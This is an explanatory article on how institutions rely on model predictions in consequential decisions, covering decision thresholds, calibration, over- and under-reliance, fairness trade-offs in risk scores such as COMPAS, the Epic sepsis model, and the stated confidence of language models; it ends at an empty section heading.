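# Governing the use of model predictions in high-stakes decisions

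## What does it mean to decide on a model's prediction?

Many institutions now consult a statistical model before making a serious decision about a person. A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial may see a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. According to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), more than 60% of the US population lived in jurisdictions whose courts used such scores. Banks look at an estimated chance of default, and surgeons look at the probability that a tumour is malignant.

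A prediction here is a model's output about something not yet known. It may be a probability, a score, a class, a ranking or a forecast, and the model may be anything from a short regression formula to a large language model. A decision is consequential when it has a legal or similarly serious effect on someone, as decisions about bail, treatment, credit, jobs or military strikes do. The governance of predictions covers the working habits, professional standards and laws that shape how much people rely on predictions and determine who is accountable for the result.

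### Prediction, values and decision

Suppose a hospital doctor opens a patient's record and sees a predicted 12% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over the next few hours. The doctor can order blood cultures and start antibiotics now, or wait and look again later. The decision depends on both the prediction and value judgments about how bad it would be to miss a case of sepsis and how bad it would be to give antibiotics to someone who does not need them. The prediction does not include those judgments, so two doctors can both accept the 12% and still disagree about what to do, without either being mistaken about the facts.

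In real hospitals the separation is less clear. Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital record software, supplies a sepsis model that 731 hospitals were using in August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. The score is not a probability (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*), and each health system chooses the score that triggers an alert.

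Wong and colleagues examined 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and calculated the cut-off score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. Only 13% to 26% of the visits that reached the cut-off involved sepsis, though this was well above the rate of about 2% to 7% among all visits. Doctors would therefore be wrong to read a score of 30 as a 30% risk. If they treat an alert as an instruction, they also adopt the value judgement that someone else made in choosing the cut-off.

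### The decision threshold

Once the values are settled, a little algebra gives the lowest probability at which acting makes sense. This is the decision threshold. Write *p* for the probability of the event. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the event would have happened: how much better off a patient who is heading for sepsis is with treatment than without it. Let *C* be the cost of acting when the event would not have happened, which here means the side effects and wasted effort of treating someone who was never going to develop sepsis. The expected gain from acting is then

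*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

and acting beats waiting whenever this is above zero. Rearranging gives the rule: act when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The rule comes from a model by Pauker and Kassirer that became a standard tool of medical decision theory. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is harm.

Suppose the benefit of treating a true case is nine times the harm of treating a false one, so *B* = 9 and *C* = 1. The threshold is 1/10, or 10%, and the patient at 12% should get antibiotics. If the 12% is accurate and 100 such patients are treated, 12 of them benefit, for a gain of 108, and the other 88 lose 1 each, which leaves the group 20 units better off. But if the model overestimates the risk and the true figure is 6%, the gain is 54 and the loss is 94, so the same policy leaves the group 40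 units worse off. The doctor's values and reasoning were sound in both cases, but the error in the prediction was enough to make treatment the wrong decision.

An error of the same proportion does no damage if the true and predicted risks are on the same side of the threshold. For example, a patient whose true risk is 30% but whose predicted risk is 60% would be treated either way. Calibration, the accuracy of stated probabilities, therefore matters most near the threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives an example of an error that does change the decision. If all the outputs of a prostate cancer model are divided by ten, it still ranks patients in the right order. But a man whose risk is 40% is told it is 4%, declines a biopsy, and may go home with an aggressive cancer.

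Vickers and colleagues show how to derive a ratio like nine to one, using a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, someone who would otherwise have had a heart attack gains ten percentage points of protection and loses one, a net benefit of nine, while everyone else loses one. The drug is therefore worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. A drug twice as effective would lower that threshold to 5%. Doctors can also choose a ratio by asking how many unnecessary procedures they would accept to find one true case.

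Reasonable people answer that question differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour; at 40%, they would accept up to three for every two. A woman with a predicted risk of 12% would have the advanced operation under the 5% threshold but not under the 40% one. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should come from medical arguments, and they reject the common practice of searching for the cut-off that maximises a statistical measure. Patients differ too. If the sepsis patient has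 reacted badly to antibiotics before and *C* is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 18%, and a 12% risk no longer justifies treatment.

The formula assumes that no further test is available and that the value of each outcome does not depend on the probability. It also adds up benefits and harms as if they fell on the same person, which is roughly true of a patient. In a bail hearing, the defendant is harmed by needless detention while other people get the benefit, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the harm against the benefit. Often nobody does so explicitly. Liu and colleagues note that a budget can determine the threshold, which then falls wherever a programme runs out of places.

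Doctors in the United States decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol, partly from a patient's predicted ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Both the predictions and the thresholds have recently changed. The older equations overstated the risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026). *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* applied the old equations and their replacement, called PREVENT, to the same 50,123 primary care patients. With PREVENT, the average predicted risk was 3.6% instead of 7.5%, and 78% fewer of the patients not already taking a statin qualified for one.

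At the old threshold of 7.5%, the new PREVENT equations would have removed about 14.3 million adults from eligibility nationally. But when the two American cardiology bodies adopted PREVENT in March 2026, they also lowered the main risk threshold to 5% and added other routes to treatment, such as kidney disease. Spitz and colleagues estimate that the net effect was to add 11.2 million eligible adults. When a doctor is deciding whether to start a statin, the predictions that matter most are those for people not already taking one. For this group, *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that the old equations came closer to the observed risk and that PREVENT underestimated it.

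### Kinds of prediction

Scores about individuals estimate whether a particular person will, for example, miss a court date, default on a loan or drop out of school. The same high score can be a reason to detain someone or to help them. Liu and colleagues describe how US courts use pretrial risk scores to decide both who is detained and who enters supervised release. In Cook County, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while in a pilot in Queens it meant counsellors and social services.

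Diagnostic outputs concern something that is already true but not yet established. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads CT scans of the head, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability of bleeding. A radiologist can check the output by looking at the same scan, but a judge given a prediction about whether a defendant will attend court next month cannot yet check it.

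Language models can now also forecast world events. An official might ask one how likely a ceasefire is to hold until the end of March, and get back a percentage with several paragraphs of reasoning. Such events happen once, and there may be few comparable cases for estimating a base rate. The written reasoning also makes the answer harder to mark right or wrong than a simple yes or no. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's output can be partly correct, and that fluent, confident wording makes errors hard to spot.

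### Who is involved

The developer, called the "provider" in EU law, builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own decisions. The decision-maker is the person who sees the prediction and makes the decision, and the affected person is the one the decision is about. For the sepsis score, these are Epic, the hospital system, the doctor and the patient.

The developer, the deployer, the decision-maker and the affected persons each know and control different things. The developer knows how the model works but not the wards it will run on. Liu and colleagues write that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build their own model and cannot count on a vendor's performance figures to hold for their own population. The deployer chooses the alert threshold and the staffing. The decision-maker has the case at hand and perhaps very little time. Affected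 persons usually have the least control, since they can only respond to, appeal or contest a decision. A forecast of war or an epidemic may affect a whole population, with no individual in a position to appeal.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can make a mistake by following a prediction when they should not, or by ignoring one they should follow.

| | Person follows the model | Person sets the model aside |
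|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance on oneself |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance, ten of which used this simple scheme. Most of the others also considered what the person would have decided alone. This matters because if a doctor was going to miss the diagnosis anyway and the model misses it too, the table records over-reliance, although the model changed nothing. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) therefore compares the model's advice with the answer the person would have reached without it. On this stricter definition, over-reliance means following a wrong output when the person could have done better alone, and under-reliance means rejecting a right output when the person's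 own judgement is worse.

A 12% risk prediction is not wrong just because the patient stays well. Of 100 patients at 12% risk, about 88 will stay well, and a doctor whose threshold for treatment is 10% is still right to treat them all. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish judging reliance on a model by how the case turned out ("outcome-graded") from judging it by whether following the model was a sensible policy ("strategy-graded"). Following an adviser who is usually better than oneself can be sound even when the adviser is wrong.

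A hospital cannot detect over-reliance by counting how often its doctors agree with the model, because the two often agree simply because both are right. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the model's answer *given that the person's own answer was different*. Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans for bleeding, first alone and then with the model's yes or no. Alone, the radiologist matches the model on 85 scans. After seeing the model's answers, the radiologist switches to them in 10 of the 15 disagreements. The final agreement rate is 95%, but the level of reliance is 67%.

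Following the model in 67% of disputed scans can be too little. Suppose the model was right in 12 of the 15 disputed scans, and the radiologist followed it in seven of those and in all three where it was wrong. The radiologist would have made eight errors, three of over-reliance and five of under-reliance. Following the model every time would have produced only three errors, all of which the table would class as over-reliance. By the definition Guo and colleagues propose, a radiologist who couldn't tell the good advice from the bad was therefore relying on the model too little, despite agreeing with it 95% of the time. They also distinguish between the loss from following the model too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A radiologist who followed it in ten disputed cases, but only where it was right, would have made two errors.

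Judging whether someone relied on a model's prediction requires knowing what they thought before seeing it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out the eight combinations of a right or wrong first judgement, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final decision. Without the first judgement, only four can be distinguished. Experimenters can ask for a first judgement, but hospitals and courts seldom record one, so their logs are weak evidence of either over-reliance or under-reliance.

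Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, is one cause of over-reliance. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, mentions drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this habit of mind from the behavior of over-reliance, and both from trust. Someone may distrust a model but follow it anyway because the queue of cases is long. The opposite tendency, avoiding a model even when its advice is accurate, is called algorithm aversion.

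### Means of influence

Deployers can change procedures, for instance by having doctors write down their own judgement before they see the score. They can also train staff and tell them where a model tends to fail. Professional bodies issue rules, as the cardiologists did when they moved the statin threshold. Legislatures and courts impose duties, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems. They also decide who pays when something goes wrong.

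These measures can work against each other. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A hospital does this if it requires a doctor to sign off on every alert but allows only thirty seconds for each. The Straits Times column calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The person takes the blame when the larger system fails, as the front of a car takes the impact in a crash.

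## When can a model's probabilities be trusted?

A doctor who treats every patient above a 10% risk of sepsis needs a calibrated model, one whose 10% means 10%. Write *C* for the probability that a model states and *Z* for what happens, with *Z* = 1 if the event occurs and *Z* = 0 if it does not. The model is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(*Z* = 1 | *C*) = *C*

which means that among all the cases with a stated probability of 20%, the event occurs in 20%. A test of calibration therefore needs many cases and a record of how each one turned out.

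### Measuring calibration

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients and afterwards counts the cases of sepsis at each level of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Patients who developed sepsis | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The model is calibrated at 5% and 20%, but it overstates the risk for patients in the bottom row. The expected calibration error, which is the gap between predicted and observed risk averaged over all 1,000 patients, is two percentage points.

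The Brier score measures the accuracy of probabilities more broadly. It is the average of (*C* − *Z*)² over all cases, so zero is perfect and lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.1045. For predictions grouped like these, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted and observed risk, so a low value is good, despite the name. Here only the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 80% contribute to it, so it is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.004. Resolution is the average squared distance between the observed frequency in each row and the base rate, which is 15% in this hospital. A high value is good because it means the model separates patients who differ in risk. Here it is 0.027. Uncertainty is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. It depends only on the base rate, so no model can change it.

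A forecaster who gives every patient a 15% risk is perfectly calibrated, because 15% of the patients develop sepsis. But the forecasts have zero resolution, and their Brier score of 0.1275 is worse than the miscalibrated model's. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a language model likewise has no calibration error if it gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, but that this confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

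With a treatment threshold of 10%, a hospital using the constant forecast would treat all 1,000 patients. Using the model in the table, it would treat 400, including 120 of the 150 with sepsis. The threshold implies that the benefit of treating a patient with sepsis is nine times the harm of treating a patient without it. If that harm counts as one unit, treating everyone gives a net gain of 500 units and following the model gives 800.

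Discrimination is a model's ability to tell cases apart. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it would stay the same if the model doubled its risk estimate for every patient.

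*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how much miscalibration can matter. Researchers tested two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on two million patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but the Framingham model overestimated the risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. A health service that chose by AUC alone would have picked the worse model and treated almost twice as many men.

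Calibration also comes in degrees. A basic check compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, and a stricter one compares them at each level of risk, as the table does. The strictest standard, which Van Calster and colleagues call utopian, requires them to match for every combination of patient characteristics. Patients in a row with a calibrated 20% risk may therefore have different individual risks, and half might be at 10% and half at 30%.

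### Why calibration fails in new settings

When a model is used in a new place, or conditions change where it is already in use, its calibration usually worsens more than its discrimination, often because the base rate is different. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres. The tumour was malignant in 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres and in 10% elsewhere.

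Suppose a model is calibrated at the cancer centres and gives one woman a 40% risk. If her scan results are equally strong evidence everywhere, we can get her odds at an ordinary hospital by multiplying her odds at the cancer centres by (10/90) ÷ (26/74), or about 0.32. The odds fall from 0.67 to 0.21, a risk of about 17%. The model will still output 40% unless it has an input for the type of centre.

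The base rate alone does not determine whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk. A model of coronary artery disease was built on patients of whom 31% had the disease, yet it overestimated risk when other researchers tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% of patients had the disease. A model of death from COVID-19, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, predicted too many deaths on average, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.65. In a new setting, that ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could also predict too few deaths.

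A model may also depend on how a particular hospital works. One model that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78, which fell to 0.67 when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52 when they also matched patients on the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. Most of the model's apparent skill had come from facts about the patients and the hospital that were already on file, so a hospital with different scanners could not rely on the model to perform as well.

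Better treatment can make an old model overestimate risk. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, and researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, its average prediction was 5.6% and the actual death rate was 4.1%. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUC showed no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

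### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it with little outside testing. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on the university's patients. They compared its scores with later evidence of sepsis in the records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

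Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but researchers measured 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. With the cut-off at a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom a warning is most useful.

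The two sets of figures differ mainly because the teams defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset from the moment a doctor responded, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh argued that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and removed scores that came after a doctor had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think Epic had made an error in its analysis.

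The 2021 study covered one academic medical centre, and results elsewhere varied widely. Tuttle and colleagues cite external tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools, not just the sepsis model, generally performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures.

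Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can train on its own records. In 2026, Wong and colleagues compared both versions at four health systems. The AUC was 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one, which was better on every measure at every site. False alarms are still common. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

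*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under three standard definitions, sepsis occurred in 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9% of visits, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition that fitted best, the score, read as a percentage, differed from the observed risk by an average of about five percentage points, which is more than the base rate.

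Easy cases raise the overall AUC. The emergency department sent the patient home in 68% of visits. Among the patients it admitted, who are harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

### Calibration and fairness between groups

A model can be calibrated for a whole population but not for particular groups within it. Even if it is calibrated for every group, it can still make more mistakes about one of them. The best-known case is COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

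In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the following two years. Its report, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, treats any score above 4 as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black people and 23% of white people had been rated higher risk. Among those who did, 28% of black people and 48% of white people had low scores.

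Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a high score meant the same thing for both races. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants in the higher-risk group reoffended, which largely supports this claim. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) also found that the scores were roughly calibrated within each race. A judge who wants to know how likely a high-scoring defendant is to reoffend has reason to accept Northpointe's standard, but a defendant who is not going to reoffend cares more about the chance of getting a high score anyway. Among defendants who did not reoffend, that chance was twice as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

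Chouldechova showed that the two standards conflict whenever the base rates differ. Let *p* be the base rate of reoffending in a group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. These are related by

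FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 50%, 500 people will reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since 60% of flagged people reoffend, it must also flag about 233 people who will not, or 47% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the group with a base rate of 20%, the tool flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and about 93 of the 800 non-reoffenders, or only 12%.

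Raising the false positive rate to 47% in the group with the lower reoffending rate would remove the gap in false positive rates, but then only 27% of the people flagged in that group would reoffend. Lowering the other group's false positive rate to 12% would also remove the gap, but keeping the share of flagged people who reoffend at 60% would then mean missing more than 80% of that group's reoffenders. In Broward County, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable once a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

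*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off. It considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

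The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of non-reoffenders. In a calibrated group, the average score of everyone equals the base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*. Rearranging gives (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If *y* is above zero, *x* and *y* allow only one value of *p*, so two groups with the same *x* and *y* must have the same base rate. If *y* is zero, *x* must be 1, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. The argument applies equally to a judge's own estimates, because it doesn't depend on how the scores were produced.

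The conflict may be small in practice. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a lower bound on how unequal the groups' average scores must be. For a calibrated score, the bound is the difference in base rates multiplied by the average distance between score and outcome. With base rates 12 points apart and an average distance of 0.4, it is about five percentage points. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, likewise found that many models can satisfy several criteria at once if small differences are acceptable. For example, with Broward County's base rates and a false negative rate of 37% for both races, if 66% of flagged black defendants and 56% of flagged white defendants reoffended, the false positive rates would be 34% and 32%.

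Whoever sets a court's rules must therefore decide which inequality to accept. Applying one threshold to everyone treats people with the same estimated risk alike, but it generally leads to more false alarms in the group with the higher base rate. Equalising the error rates usually requires a different threshold for each group, so a court may detain one person and release another with the same risk. The choice is easier when a high score leads to help with transport or housing rather than jail.

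Calibration within groups is also a weak guarantee. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a lender that judges applicants only by their postcode. If black and white applicants in the same area default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated for both races. But a reliable black applicant in an area with many defaults gets a bad score because the lender ignored everything else. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also measured reoffending by arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and a score calibrated to arrests may not be calibrated to crime.

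### How far to trust a language model's confidence

A language model can attach a percentage to any answer, and researchers can check how often the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put six sets of questions to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

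In one test, models were given a person's sex and current age. They estimated the age at which the person would die, then the probability that this estimate was within a given number of years. The true probability came from official life tables. When the estimate had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long seen in people. Models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others.

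Newer models are still overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models in July 2026. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being correct. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reported more favourable results. On Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90% of the models' high-confidence answers were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. These results can both be true because overconfidence is worst on questions that are hard for the model.

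Stated confidence also shifts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told three models to answer as an expert, as a layperson, or as someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' stated confidence changed in line with stereotypes, while their accuracy stayed the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence to an answer presented as their own than to one presented as the user's, which worsened their calibration.

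Models seem to be poorly calibrated partly because of how they report confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but this signal was almost unrelated to the confidence they expressed. Steering the output to match that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models do not normally have.

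A confidence figure is most useful to a user when it is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *GRACE* (2025), which compared models with human quiz players, found that the models were more overconfident than people on wrong answers and relatively underconfident on right ones. Users often fail to correct for this overconfidence. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that speakers of different languages rely too much on such models. It also cites evidence that people prefer answers that sound certain, and that a medium level of stated uncertainty can increase their trust.

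Most answers use words to express confidence, and readers may disagree about what those words mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) therefore treats a statement's confidence as a range of probabilities that readers might infer from the whole passage, rather than one number attached to a word like "probably". A developer might calibrate the percentage at the end of an answer and still mislead people who judge confidence by the tone of the preceding paragraphs.

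### What a deployer can be asked to show

The most direct evidence is a test on the deployer's own cases. Before deciding whether to use the Epic model, Mass General Brigham ran it and stored its scores without showing them to doctors. Such a test can measure calibration, discrimination and the number of false alarms at the intended cut-off, overall and for the main groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues suggest at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If 2.9% of visits involve sepsis, finding 200 patients with it takes about 7,000 visits. A deployer that uses a language model's stated confidence can run the same kind of test on questions from its own work, with the exact prompts its staff will use.

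Hospitals can also ask for studies that follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting research on clinical prediction models. Its predecessor, TRIPOD, already called for researchers to report calibration, yet *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that studies of machine learning models omit it more often than any other performance measure. TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a poor model. Both 2026 evaluations of Epic's second version followed the guideline and found many false alarms.

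After launch, a deployer can compare the average prediction with the observed event rate every few months, which would have exposed EuroSCORE's drift. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a more detailed check at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York. Researchers there examined whether the model's calibration had changed for different groups of patients since launch, and tested a recalibrated version. Once doctors act on a model's warnings, however, they may prevent some of the predicted events, which can make an accurate model appear to overestimate the risk.

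If the predictions are too high or too low overall, the simplest repair multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, as in the ovarian tumour example. If they are also too extreme, the deployer can pull them towards the average, and with enough local data it can re-estimate the whole model. The simpler repairs leave the ranking of patients unchanged, so they cannot fix a model that ranks patients poorly. They can still change who gets treated. If a hospital treats only patients with predictions above 70%, correcting the 80% in the table to 60% means all 100 of those patients no longer qualify.

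## When does an accurate prediction lead to a bad decision?

A hospital can adjust a risk score until 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the predicted outcome, and still treat the wrong patients. The score may predict something other than the outcome the hospital cares about. It may also predict what happens under the usual treatment, when the doctor needs to know what would happen without it. Courts and banks also never learn how the people they denied release or a loan would have behaved. When staff act on a prediction, they may change the outcome.

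### The wrong target

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. To choose the patients, they buy algorithms that score everyone's risk. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

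The algorithm predicted future health care costs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that these predictions were well calibrated for both races, meaning that black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so a black patient who cost $5,000 was on average sicker than a white patient who cost the same amount. The programme automatically selected patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk. At that level, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected, and Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that their share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

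A more accurate model of costs would have had the same fault, and comparing predicted costs with actual costs could not have revealed it. The manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a new prediction target that combined costs with health. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, the new target cut the bias by 84%.

The outcome a decision-maker cares about (the construct) often differs from the recorded variable a model predicts (the target). *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists both for eight influential systems. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania wants to know which children are at risk of maltreatment, but its screening tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care or be the subject of several referrals within two years. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours,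 teachers and social workers do, so a family that is reported more often can get a higher score even if its children are no less safe.

### Prediction without cause

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

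Suppose a hospital usually sends patients with asthma to intensive care, where their risk of death is 5%, and that their risk at home would be 25%. A model trained on the hospital's records will predict 5%, and the next year's records will confirm it. But a doctor who uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% will raise these patients' risk to 25%. The model predicts the risk under the usual treatment, but the doctor needs to know the risk both with and without treatment. The difference is the benefit of treating, which can't be calculated from a single predicted risk.

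The project's most accurate models were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But the researchers judged the networks too dangerous to use on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they had no way of finding similar patterns that nobody had thought to look for. The logistic regression model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

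Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a model that displays the effect of each factor as a graph. On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, it matched or beat the less readable methods they tried. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because such patients get earlier or more intensive care. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana pointed out that the uncorrected model is right for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under ordinary care. Using the same predictions to decide who needs that care would be dangerous, because these patients could be denied the treatment that probably lowers their risk.

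### Outcomes that nobody sees

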